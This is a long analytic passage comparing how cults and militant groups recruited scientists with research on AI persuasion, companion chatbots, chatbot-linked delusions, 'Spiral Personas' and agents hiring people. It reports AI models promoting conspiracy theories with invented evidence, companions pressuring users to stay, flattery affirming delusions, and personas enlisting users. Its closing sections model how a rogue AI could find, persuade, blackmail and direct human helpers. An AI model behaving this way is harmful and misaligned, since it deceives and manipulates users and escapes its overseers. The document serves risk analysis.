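In November 1978 the American preacher Jim Jones and more than 900 of his followers died in a mass suicide and murder at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana. According to *Religious Movements* (Barker, 1986), many people could explain the deaths only by mind control, and they became more sympathetic to "deprogrammers," whom parents paid to kidnap their adult children from new religions and hold them until they gave up their faith. Psychologists and psychiatrists who wrote about the subject tended to believe in brainwashing, while sociologists tended to dismiss it, though there were dissenters on both sides.

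Some of the best evidence of manipulation comes from people who watched recruiters at work. The anthropologist Galanti attended a three-day Unification Church workshop in Northern California under an assumed identity, which she describes in *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (1984). She saw none of the brainwashing techniques she had expected, but she was struck by how the members still influenced her through subtle social pressure. People who did not know what to look for were probably more vulnerable than she was.

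Recruiters also lied. Members of the Church acknowledged that it had recruited about half of its new members by deception in the early 1970s, and recruitment around San Francisco was generally covert. A person who does not know which group has invited him cannot make an informed choice about going, even if nobody stops him from leaving.

The main evidence against brainwashing is Barker's finding that 90 percent of the people exposed to the Unification Church's methods did not join. That would be very unlikely if the methods were as irresistible as deprogrammers claimed. Psychological tests also gave little support to the idea that converts were unusually weak or disturbed.

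Former members gave darker accounts, but researchers did not hear from all of them equally. Barker writes that supporters of the brainwashing account relied heavily on people who had been deprogrammed, and that these people condemned their old movements much more strongly than those who had left on their own. In one survey of 426 former members of various groups, 70 percent had been deprogrammed and 44 percent came from the Unification Church. Deprogrammers tell their captives that the group controlled their minds, so it is not surprising that many captives later said the same.

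Defenders of the mind-control account reasonably reply to the attrition figures that they never said it worked on everyone. They point out that only about 1 percent of the audience at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward when he asked them to, and those people then went back to their families and jobs. By comparison, they argue, turning 4 percent of a workshop's participants into full-time members who stay for two years is remarkable.

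But the 4 percent may have been unusual people who would have joined something like the Church anyway. To find out, a researcher would have to randomly assign similar people to either a high-pressure workshop or a relaxed one that taught the same beliefs. Nobody in this dispute seems to have done so. The attrition figures show that ordinary people could resist the Church, but they don't rule out that pressure and deception won over some people who would otherwise have stayed away.

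The main alternative to the brainwashing theory is that people convert themselves. Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) describe conversion in this view as a gradual and rational search for self-realization, while the older view treats the convert as more passive and acted on by outside forces. Several of Aum's scientists fit the newer view, since they read Asahara's books and sought him out. It fits most of the Nichiren Shoshu converts less well, because they had not been searching for a religion when a friend brought them along and came to see the movement as the answer only later.

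Both sides had interests at stake. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, argues that the idea of brainwashing suited nearly everyone except the new religions, because it relieved parents, former members and society of blame. It also helped established churches attack their competitors. Barker had attended conferences that the Unification Church paid for, and defended other scholars who did. Her critics called her an apologist for cults, though she also gave evidence against such groups in court. The Church's hospitality is a reason to read her opinions carefully, but it is unlikely to have distorted a count of who joined and who left.

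Much of the argument also confuses joining a group with obeying it afterwards. *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self*, a defense of the idea of coercive influence, describes programs that change a person's view of the world, have his peers monitor him and then use social and material sanctions to keep him in line. This describes an Aum commune, where members had given up their property and could not easily leave, much better than it describes Hirose reading a book by himself in 1988. But the people in the communes had already converted, so such methods could have kept them obedient without having recruited them.

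Aum's leaders tried mind control and failed, and they also accused others of it. Ota describes a special feature in an Aum magazine from February 1995, the month before the subway attack, in which the group warned that the devil was controlling people through sports, gourmet food and sex.

### Engineers among Islamist militants

*Engineers of Jihad* (2016), by the social scientists Gambetta and Hertog, compared people in violent Islamist groups by what they had studied, which none of the studies above did. Its main sample covered 497 people from 35 nationalities and 36 groups over three decades, according to Reading Religion's review of the book.

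They could establish the level of education of 335 of these people, of whom 231 had been to university, according to a summary by the website New Age Islam. They knew what 207 had studied. In their 2016 article for Foreign Affairs, the two reported that 93 of those 207, or 45 percent, had studied engineering. The comparison figure is 11.6 percent, apparently the share of engineers among students in the same countries.

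The size of the gap depends on the comparison. An earlier version of the research, with a slightly smaller sample, compared the militants with male students only and weighted the countries by the number of militants from each. Engineers made up 18 percent of that comparison group. This comparison seems fairer, since most engineering students and most militants are men. It makes engineers about two and a half times as common among the militants as expected, down from about four times in the first comparison. *Why do so many jihadis have engineering degrees?*, an article in Maclean's, gives a figure of 14 times, but this probably compares the militants with whole populations, in which most people have no degree.

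The sample has gaps, but they probably don't invalidate the findings. The education of 162 of the 497 people is unknown. Journalists are more likely to look into a leader's past than a foot soldier's, so the sample may make militants look better educated than they were. The gaps matter less for what graduates studied. Even if none of the 24 graduates whose subject is unknown studied engineering, engineers would still make up 40 percent of the graduates. That share could still be too high if reporters were more likely to mention an engineering degree than, say, a business degree because it suggests an ability to make bombs.

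Engineers are also common among militants in the West. Of 71 who had been to university, 45 percent had studied engineering at some point, compared with 16.2 percent of students generally, according to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers. An earlier count put the share at 59 percent, but it included only 22 people whose subjects were known. Figures from such small samples can change a lot, though both shares are well above 16 percent.

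### Blocked careers and a taste for order

Gambetta and Hertog put much of this down to disappointed ambition in the Muslim world. Cherif (2016) explains in a review of their book that engineers had high status in the first years after colonial rule, and many young people from poor families saw an engineering degree as the way up. From the 1970s, the region's economies could no longer give them the careers they had expected. Men who had worked hard for a prestigious degree and then could not find a decent job were likely to feel cheated, and some of them turned to violent Islamism.

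The best evidence for this explanation comes from Saudi Arabia, where the economy kept hiring engineers. Of 20 Saudi militants whose field of study was known, only two had studied engineering. The sample is small, but the share of engineers is far lower than in the other countries.

Blocked careers are a weaker explanation in the West, where graduates had better prospects. Militants there were much less likely to have been to university, yet engineers were still overrepresented among those who had. The sociologists therefore add a second explanation, that engineering attracts people who like order and clear answers. Reading Religion lists four traits that the sociologists think such people share with religious extremists: a tendency to feel disgust, a need for firm conclusions, a sharp division between insiders and outsiders, and a liking for simple explanations of society's problems. The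 sociologists give most weight to the need for firm conclusions.

Engineers are almost absent from violent left-wing groups, where students of the humanities and social sciences are common, but they do appear in far-right ones. In a 1984 survey of American academics, 46 percent of male engineers were both conservative and religious, a higher share than in any other field. An earlier survey found the same pattern among engineering students, even in their first two years, so their courses probably did not create it.

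But nobody gave these personality tests to the militants. The argument therefore depends on two inferences, from a man's degree to his likely personality and from his personality to his politics, and either can be wrong. A survey of 16 mostly Western countries gave weaker results than the American one. Engineers there were no more religious than other graduates, although they combined religious and right-wing views more often than chance would predict. A taste for hierarchy and tradition also does not explain why engineers in Iran and Turkey joined left-wing revolutionary groups in large numbers in the 1970s, so local conditions must have mattered too.

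Benjamin Crace, who reviewed the book for Reading Religion, thinks it relies too heavily on one correlation. He objects that it discusses jihad without quoting the Quran, and so leaves out reasons the militants themselves would have given, such as the promise of paradise. This is a fair criticism of the book as an account of motives. It weakens the explanation of why engineers in particular are so common among militants less, because Muslims with other degrees had heard the same promises.

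Gambetta and Hertog looked for evidence that violent groups recruit engineers to build bombs and found none. Groups chose people mainly for their trustworthiness and dedication, and a few specialists could build all the bombs they needed. Many of the engineers in Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, held senior posts with no technical duties.

Still, recruiters may have paid some attention to skills. According to an intelligence dossier published by a British newspaper in 2005, extremists on campuses were seeking students with technical qualifications, especially in engineering and computing. The two sociologists knew of this report and thought recruiters might be looking for a type of mind, curious but respectful of authority. The recruiters could equally have wanted people who could build things. The research also came too early to include most of Islamic State's recruits, and that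 group openly advertised for scientists once it held territory.

### Does scientific training protect people?

Research on engineers is a poor guide to the specialists who made weapons for Aum, because the key ones were a chemist, a virologist, physicists and doctors. In the earlier sample of Islamist militants, 78 had studied engineering and only 23 had studied medicine, pharmacy or science. Nonviolent Islamist movements in eight countries attracted graduates in those other subjects at least as strongly as they attracted engineers. So people trained in medicine or science did join Islamist movements, but fewer of them than engineers went on to violence.

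That may be because medicine or science offers some protection against violence, because of the kind of person who chooses to study medicine, or because doctors have better job prospects in some countries. Being doctors did not keep Ikuo Hayashi and Tomomasa Nakagawa from killing for Asahara.

Gambetta and Hertog claim they can guess, almost perfectly in some disciplines, which kind of extremism will attract a graduate. Even if they are right, this only helps predict which cause a graduate would favor. It cannot identify the tiny number of engineers who will become violent, and an employer who treated an engineering degree as a warning sign would suspect thousands of innocent people for every militant he found.

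Nobody knows whether training in chemistry or biology raises the risk of conversion, lowers it or makes little difference. Finding out would require a study like Barker's, one that recorded what people had studied before they met the group and then followed all of them, including those who lost interest. Religious movements have rarely allowed such access, and violent ones have good reason to refuse it.

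Her figures show how little we can learn from Aum's list of scientists alone. Of the people who volunteered for the Unification Church's workshops, 4 percent were still committed two years later. At that rate, Asahara would have needed to interest about 150 young scientists to end up with six. Aum sold books, taught yoga and sent Asahara to lecture at leading universities, so probably far more than 150 students of science and medicine came across it. If thousands did, his success rate was much lower than the Church's. The six men had also largely selected themselves, since most had been looking for something before they found Aum.

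A low conversion rate is still a concern, because a group that wants a weapon may need only one or two of the right people. Aum converted one good chemist, Tsuchiya. He first visited the group in April 1989 and did not start work on nerve agents until 1993, so Aum had to keep him about twice as long as most of Barker's converts stayed in the Unification Church.

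## What AI systems have done to persuade and enlist people

Experiments on AI persuasion have an advantage over most research on cults because researchers can randomly assign people to talk with a persuasive AI or one that discusses a neutral topic, and then count everyone, including those who were not persuaded. These experiments are good evidence about opinions and small favors. The evidence is weaker about friendships with chatbots, and weakest about people who take serious risks for one.

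### Changing an opinion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Their paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, chatted with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The chats lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

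A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, more than some models thought to be much larger did. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, conversations with GPT-4o retained 36 to 42 percent of their original effect.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to offer facts and evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than those told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to a person's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the person's views and background added less than a point. Other researchers disagree about tailoring, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) mentions an experiment in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile were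 significantly more persuasive.

When instructed to use facts, GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

Larger models persuaded people somewhat better. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the later stages of training were 3.5 points apart. A company's decisions about later training may therefore affect a model's persuasiveness more than its size does.

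### Conspiracy theories

In 2024 the psychologist Thomas Costello and two colleagues reported that short conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. This seemed encouraging because the AI used evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues then tested whether an AI could also increase such belief (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and assigned each person to an AI that argued for or against it.

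The first of four experiments used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. It raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o did about as well in both directions. People who talked to the AI that promoted the theory rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than did people who talked to the AI that debunked it.

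One participant in a study was initially 49 percent confident that the government used aircraft trails to control people's behavior. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence for this, the participant's confidence rose to 99 percent. It fell to 10 percent after the researchers had the AI correct its false claims. Participants' average belief was also lower after the corrections than it had been at the start.

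Someone whose belief can go from 49 to 99 to 10 in one sitting has not converted in the way Aum's renunciates did. The participants had given up nothing for their new belief and had no friends who shared it, so they lost nothing by dropping it. The correction also came immediately, whereas many of Asahara's followers had years to build their lives around what he told them.

The AI changed what people believed more than what they were willing to say in public. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Two of the models that argued for a conspiracy theory increased the share of people willing to post in its favor by about 9 percentage points, which could have been chance. Models that argued against a conspiracy theory reduced that share by an average of 24 percentage points.

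An instruction to use only accurate information made GPT-4o about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. When told to promote them, the newer GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them instead, but Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied. So whether an AI will mislead people on request depends partly on its developer's choices.

People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. More education made people slightly more resistant, but the difference was so small that there is little reason to expect a scientific degree to offer much protection.

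AI can also reduce belief in newer conspiracy theories, when there is less evidence to draw on. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran two experiments, one within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the other within days of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both, discussing the theory with an AI lowered belief by about 7 points compared with a chat on an unrelated topic. It did not change support for political violence in the second experiment, but that support was already low. Evidence that the effect carried over to later events was mixed.

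### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders. To give the humans a good chance of winning, the researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. They also tested professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, as well as the best performers in an online persuasion tournament and ordinary people. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

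AI shifted opinions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people, 6.9 for canvassers, 7.2 for the tournament's best performers and 8.3 for debaters. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, while 24 to 34 percent did after talking to a human, depending on the group.

The AI won mostly because it was fast. It wrote replies of about 294 words in less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Some debaters came back after eight hours of coaching, in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still lost. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters.

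At full speed, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, roughly three times as many as when the researchers slowed it down. Participants were very bad at telling which claims were false. The advantage might shrink in speech, because 294 words take about two minutes to say aloud.

When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. A shift of 1.9 points from one conversation could matter in a close election but would be of little use to a group that wanted lasting loyalty. However, the participants had mostly talked to strangers for about 15 minutes, and the researchers do not know whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

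In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The researchers compared the AI with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the earlier conversations with the AI nor those with the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

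### Signing a petition

Persuading someone to act may be a different skill from changing their opinion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to visit a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organization behind the petition. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

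The AI changed opinions most when it argued from facts. Although this approach still won many signatures, it won fewer than any other. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but it got signatures mainly from people who already did.

This fits the history of human groups, which often found recruits among people already looking for something like them. If the same is true of bigger requests, an AI would be more dangerous to an organization if some of its employees already sympathized with the AI's aims. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk. Most people who sign one for animal welfare would never break into a laboratory, and an experiment on petitions cannot identify the few who might.

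Researchers also paid people to talk to the AI in these experiments, and both the petition study and the earlier work on opinions warn that it may be hard to get people to do so without payment. Companion chatbots already have people's attention, because their users choose to come back.

### Keeping up a relationship

In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). About 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least three-quarters of the companion users must have had one too. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others. Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI, AI made them lonelier, or something else caused both.

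Almost half of the young Australians who had an AI friend gave the relationship a high rating, compared with 12 percent in Poland. In most countries, a medium rating was the most common.

Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI. Of these users, 39 percent had turned to it for decisions about a career or education, 26 percent to explore spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs, and 11 percent to think about how to vote. The survey does not show how many followed the advice.

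*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the best experiment on attachment to AI. The researchers adjusted a language model's inner workings to make it warmer or colder, in five steps. The warmer versions joked, claimed experiences of their own and expressed interest in a relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

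At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. People who talked to the warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also felt less understood over time. A month of use gave them no discernible benefit to their mental or social health.

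Participants did become attached to the AI, but only modestly. Their sadness rose most in the final week, when they were about to lose access, and many people feel a little sad when something pleasant ends. Moderately warm versions produced more attachment than the warmest ones. Giving the AI a memory of earlier chats did not make it more appealing.

The topic of conversation affected how much people relied on the AI more than warmth did. Participants assigned to discuss emotional and personal subjects scored almost 9 points higher on reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice, than those who discussed politics. Acting on advice one has asked for is a much smaller step than doing the AI a favor that requires some sacrifice. But friendship drew many people into the Unification Church before they accepted its doctrine, so even a moderate attachment to an AI might make a later request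 more effective.

In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users said their AI companions had claimed to need them, called the relationship irreplaceable, and made their love depend on how much the user put into the relationship. Users felt pressured to reassure the companion and to stay, or to come back after leaving. Interviews cannot show how common this is. A company that profits from frequent use has a reason to build such a companion, but a model could also have learned these lines from romantic fiction without anyone intending it.

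### Delusions

Some people have formed delusions while talking to chatbots. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 185 reports from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. A support group, the Human Line Project, had collected the reports. Clinicians judged that 102 of them described delusions. In 50 of those, the chatbot had affirmed the person's beliefs.

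Nearly half of the people with delusions believed the AI was conscious. Others had religious or mystical beliefs, and 16 thought they had made a scientific discovery. Delusions of grandeur were 1.7 times as common as delusions of persecution, which fits the idea that the chatbots were flattering their users. More than half of all 185 reports mentioned isolation, a third mentioned a relationship breakdown, and 17 percent mentioned job loss.

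These figures come from people who reported harm, and nobody verified their accounts, so they cannot show how often chatbots harm people or whether the chatbot caused the illness. About a third of the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. Someone becoming psychotic may also start using a chatbot heavily because of the illness.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses records of the conversations, which are better evidence than memories. But it covers only 19 people and excludes conversations that showed no sign of delusions. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project, so the two studies may include some of the same people.

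In most of the reports, it is hard to see what the chatbot could have gained. A man who believes he has discovered a new law of physics may lose his job and his marriage, but this does not help an AI do anything. Asahara, by contrast, used his followers' beliefs to get money, labor and weapons.

### Spiral Personas

In 2025, some users started working on behalf of their chatbots. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) described AI personas, or characters that a chatbot adopts, that had convinced users to do things that promoted certain interests, including the creation of more such personas. Lopez called them "Spiral Personas" because they wrote about spirals so often. Their users decoded and passed on the personas' religious-sounding messages, and Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* calls the resulting community Spiralism.

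CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that users took on a project in about 30 percent of cases. Some set up a website or online forum, or published a long manifesto. Others saved a description of their AI's persona to recreate it in another company's model, for example moving it from GPT-4o to Claude. These people gave their own time to projects that an AI had suggested, or at least encouraged.

The 30 percent, unlike Barker's figures for the Unification Church, leaves out everyone who saw such a message and ignored it. A person who publishes a manifesto is also much easier to find than one who closes the chat, so the known cases probably overstate the share of users who took on projects.

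Some users may have posted the messages as art or as a game, without believing them. Lopez herself wrote that psychosis was the exception and that many cases were fairly benign, although she thought most of them parasitic. Some users may also have felt important and misunderstood, and wanted to publish, long before they encountered the persona, whose replies agreed with them.

*Persona Parasitology* separates what a persona intends from what helps it spread, which gives a simpler explanation than assuming the personas are trying to reproduce. A persona whose messages happen to make users copy them will become more common than one whose messages do not, much as a chain letter spreads. Such a persona could even sincerely want peaceful cooperation.

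The personas' shared interests are the best evidence for something more than flattery, because a chatbot that only echoed its users should have produced obsessions as varied as the users themselves. But users were copying one another's texts, and many were talking to the same model. According to Gizmodo, Lopez thinks GPT-4o was the only model in which the personas appeared without any prompting, so a quirk of that model could explain much of the similarity.

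The timing gives some clues to the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Lopez dates the start of Spiralism to sometime before that update and suspects that ChatGPT's new ability to remember earlier conversations was the cause. The harms that Morrin and colleagues studied mostly began between April and September 2025, which fits either explanation, but also fits the growth in the number of people using chatbots.

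### Doing a task for an AI

An AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks by itself, can get people's help by paying them instead of befriending them. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post jobs, choose workers and pay them in cryptocurrency. The jobs include making deliveries, taking photographs and attending events, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*.

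The site's reported numbers grew quickly. Its founder said it had 10,000 users within two days, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, an early report that described the site as probably a joke. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives the platform's later count of more than 776,000 people.

Many of these people may never have done any work. The JURIST writer had signed up mostly out of curiosity. In the first weeks, when the site claimed more than 70,000 workers, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles, according to Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human*. Thirty people applied to collect a package for $40, but the job remained unfinished. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looked for work on the site and earned nothing.

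The business says on the website of Y Combinator, a startup investor, that it has since found some real customers. It says people have recorded household chores to train robots, picked up supplies and taken part in an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. The company has an obvious reason to make this sound impressive. Some of the customers are robotics and AI companies, so people at those companies decided what they wanted and used the site to get it.

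The workers knew they were dealing with AI because the homepage read "AI needs your body," and the novelty was probably part of the attraction. They could not easily know who had set up the agent or why. An agent's owner might be a company, a prankster or a criminal, and the worker would see only the job. Someone who collects a package for an AI could know as little about its purpose as the driver who took Ava Avalos around the restaurants in Oregon.

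JURIST notes that no legal system recognizes an AI as a person, so it is unclear who the employer is when an AI hires someone. This could make it harder to hold anyone responsible if the job was part of a crime. Still, hiring someone to run an errand requires almost no persuasion. A courier who would deliver a sealed box for an AI would probably deliver it for a human client at the same price.

The Spiralists, by contrast, worked for nothing, and they cared about the project because they knew an AI was behind it. They were probably more committed than a paid courier, but they mostly wrote and posted messages. Neither group is known for having the skills or access of technical insiders.

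### Taking a serious risk

None of the persuasion experiments asked anyone to break the law, betray an employer or endanger other people, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve one that did. We therefore cannot infer from these experiments whether an AI could persuade a specialist to break a professional duty, such as a laboratory worker's duty to keep dangerous material locked up. The largest sacrifice in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues was £1. They mention the possibility that an AI with aims of its own might persuade the people whose job is to check it, but they did not test this.

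The reports of delusions involve much higher stakes but contain little information about specialists. The form for relatives and friends had no question about the affected person's occupation, so readers of the results can't tell whether any of these people were doctors or engineers.

Five of the 185 reports described harm to others. The clinicians often disagreed about which reports belonged in this group, partly because there were so few. Four reports from relatives or friends described a suicide. The totals do not show that a chatbot asked for any of these acts, or that the people involved would otherwise have been safe.

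For anyone worried about rogue AI, it matters whether the chatbot was pursuing an aim or agreeing with a vulnerable user. The models in the persuasion experiments did pursue an aim, which the researchers had written into their instructions. They argued for a position that many participants initially rejected, and kept arguing when people objected. The experiments show that an AI with an aim can argue for it effectively, but they don't show that AI systems form such aims by themselves.

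A chatbot that flatters its user has no such direction. If he believes he is a prophet, it tells him he is right, and if he decides next week that he is a physicist, it may agree with that too. Asahara asked Kenichi Hirose to turn down a job, but the chatbot would more likely have congratulated Hirose on taking it or refusing it, whichever he seemed to prefer.

An investigator could check the chat logs for two signs that an AI had an aim: it kept pushing in the same direction after the user resisted, and it pushed unrelated users towards the same goal. The Spiral Personas partly show the second sign, although copying and a shared model may explain it. Companions that press their users to stay come closer to the first, but they press for more conversation, which is also what their makers sell.

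A chatbot that simply agreed with its user could still be dangerous if the user had access to something dangerous. An employee with a grudge might talk himself into using that access while the chatbot praised each step. The same chatbot might also be telling a colleague to report him. Because the aim would be the employee's own, his employer would learn little by testing whether the chatbot had a plan.

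## What the cases share, and where an AI would differ

Aum, the Rajneeshees, al-Qaeda and Islamic State all needed specialists but got them in different ways. Aum appears twice in the table because it wanted different things from its scientists than from the believers who kept their jobs in the army and industry.

| Case | How the group reached them | What held them | What they delivered | What exposed them |
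|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum's scientists and doctors | Books, yoga classes and lectures, before any weapons program existed | Belief in Asahara, life in the communes, shared crimes | Sarin that killed about twenty people; biological agents that harmed nobody, as far as anyone knows | Press reports about sarin, a kidnapping, police raids, confessions |
| Aum's soldiers and company employees | Ordinary membership; lists of soldiers to recruit | Probably faith, though little is known | Entry to a Mitsubishi research center; reportedly a warning of the police raid | Lists and a computer that fell into police hands |
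| Rajneeshees | Sheela chose disciples who already lived in the commune | Devotion to Rajneesh, friendship, communal life | Food poisoning that made 751 people ill | The leaders fell out, and members testified |
| Al-Qaeda | Volunteers and a paid microbiologist | Belief or pay | No biological weapon | The American-led invasion of Afghanistan |
| Islamic State | Control of ministries and a university; job adverts | Salaries, belief, possibly fear | Sulfur mustard, which killed few people | Captured staff and the group's own records |

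### What the cases have in common

Most of the people who did the important work already belonged to the group, or worked somewhere it had taken over, before anyone asked them to help with a weapon. Masami Tsuchiya first visited Aum four years before he started working on nerve agents. Puja was running the commune's clinic, and Suleiman al-Afari was still going to his ministry office in Mosul. Groups that went to outsiders, as Aum did with Russian weapons engineers and al-Qaeda did with its paid microbiologist, got little or nothing from them.

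Islamic State is the main exception, since it advertised for scientists and some came from abroad. It could do this because it governed a city.

Strong belief did not make up for the wrong skills, as Seiichi Endo's failure with bacteria shows.

Members who refused to take part mostly kept quiet. Several disciples objected to Sheela's murder plans in 1985, but none is known to have gone to the police at the time. They had friends and a faith to protect. A stranger who gets an odd request from an AI has no such ties to it and would probably be quicker to report it. However, these groups are well known because their plots advanced so far. If a chemist turned down a violent group and called the police, the plot may have ended there and left little trace.

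### Finding and approaching people

Asahara rarely had to look for scientists, because his books and lectures brought them to him. An AI could search for people by occupation, since many researchers publish their names and employers, but it could not tell from a job title who would be willing to help.

A chatbot that people already use would be in a position more like Asahara's. Its users start the conversations, and some tell it about their loneliness, doubts about their work or religious questions. A rogue AI inside a popular product could therefore learn far more about who might be receptive than one that wrote to strangers.

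An AI would most clearly exceed these leaders' reach in the number of people it could talk to. Asahara corresponded personally with Kenichi Hirose, but could do this with only a few people. Rajneesh needed a team of typists to answer his disciples' letters. An AI could hold thousands of conversations at once and tailor each one to the person.

An AI might also use people who don't share any belief in the cause and don't know about the plan, like the driver in the Oregon poisonings. AI agents can already hire people for errands through websites such as RentAHuman. Research on conversion is of little use for estimating how many such helpers an AI could get, because they do not need to convert.

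Such helpers are of limited use. A courier cannot do skilled laboratory work, and a specialist will often recognize a dangerous request in their own field. Someone who sees only part of a job may think a request is harmless, but also cannot tell when something has gone wrong.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) mentions the possibility that language models could radicalize and recruit scientists, or manipulate them into sharing dangerous samples, but sets it aside as less specific to biology. Much of the later research on AI and biological weapons has likewise focused on what a model can teach someone who already wants to do harm.

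### Winning belief and keeping it

Hirose is the closest precedent for persuasion by text alone. Asahara's books and letters were enough to make him give up a job at NEC. The exercises in the books could give readers a strange physical experience without a teacher present. An AI could produce text with the same effects. But Hirose did his weapons work only after he had joined Aum in person and spent time among other believers.

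An AI would find it much harder to keep its recruits. Conversations with AI change opinions within minutes, but most of the effect wears off over the following months. Even Aum lost many renunciates when it let them back into ordinary life for the 1990 election campaign. Someone who talks to a chatbot in the evening usually returns to ordinary life the next morning, among colleagues who may notice that he is behaving strangely.

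An AI also could not lock anyone up, as Aum did with runaways, but it could still threaten people through a screen. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that gets into private communications and uses them for blackmail. Shared crimes helped bind Aum's inner circle in a similar way, but they also gave Kazuaki Okazaki something to use against Asahara. Someone blackmailed by an AI would also have one less reason to avoid the police, because he would have no friends in the plot to protect.

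Asahara also had years with most of his senior disciples, whereas companies replace their AI models much faster. A researcher on a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, writing for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counted four new leading models released during the trial. Some users have carried a chatbot's persona from one model to another, so a replacement does not always end the relationship. But if an AI needed four years to prepare a chemist, the relationship would have to continue through many replacements.

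For a smaller favor, such as the soldiers' warning of the police raid, none of this may be necessary.

### Directing the work

Asahara could not easily check what his disciples told him, so they could make implausible claims. In Leitenberg's example, Endo told two colleagues that he had mastered a difficult laboratory procedure in two weeks. A postdoctoral researcher in a Japanese laboratory had failed at it for six months and had to go to Paris to learn it. The colleagues were a doctor and a metallurgist, and Leitenberg thinks they probably could not have helped Endo even if Aum had given them a role in the program.

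An AI that knew the field would have had an advantage over a guru, because it would have had good reason to doubt Endo and could have assigned the work by skill instead of religious rank. But it would still depend on what its helpers told or showed it. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 40 percent of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture to it. A helper who wanted praise or payment could exaggerate his progress to an AI much as Endo did to his colleagues.

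### Could an AI have helped Endo?

If an AI can supply expertise, it may not need to recruit an expert. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the extra ability a person gains from an AI compared with other available help. Sandbrink argues that an AI could have given Endo substantial uplift. One theory of Aum's failure is that Endo did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it makes, which a chatbot could have explained. Endo also could not turn harmless bacteria into dangerous ones, though he had access to published methods. Sandbrink thinks he might have succeeded with an assistant that gave him tailored instructions and helped him work out what had gone wrong.

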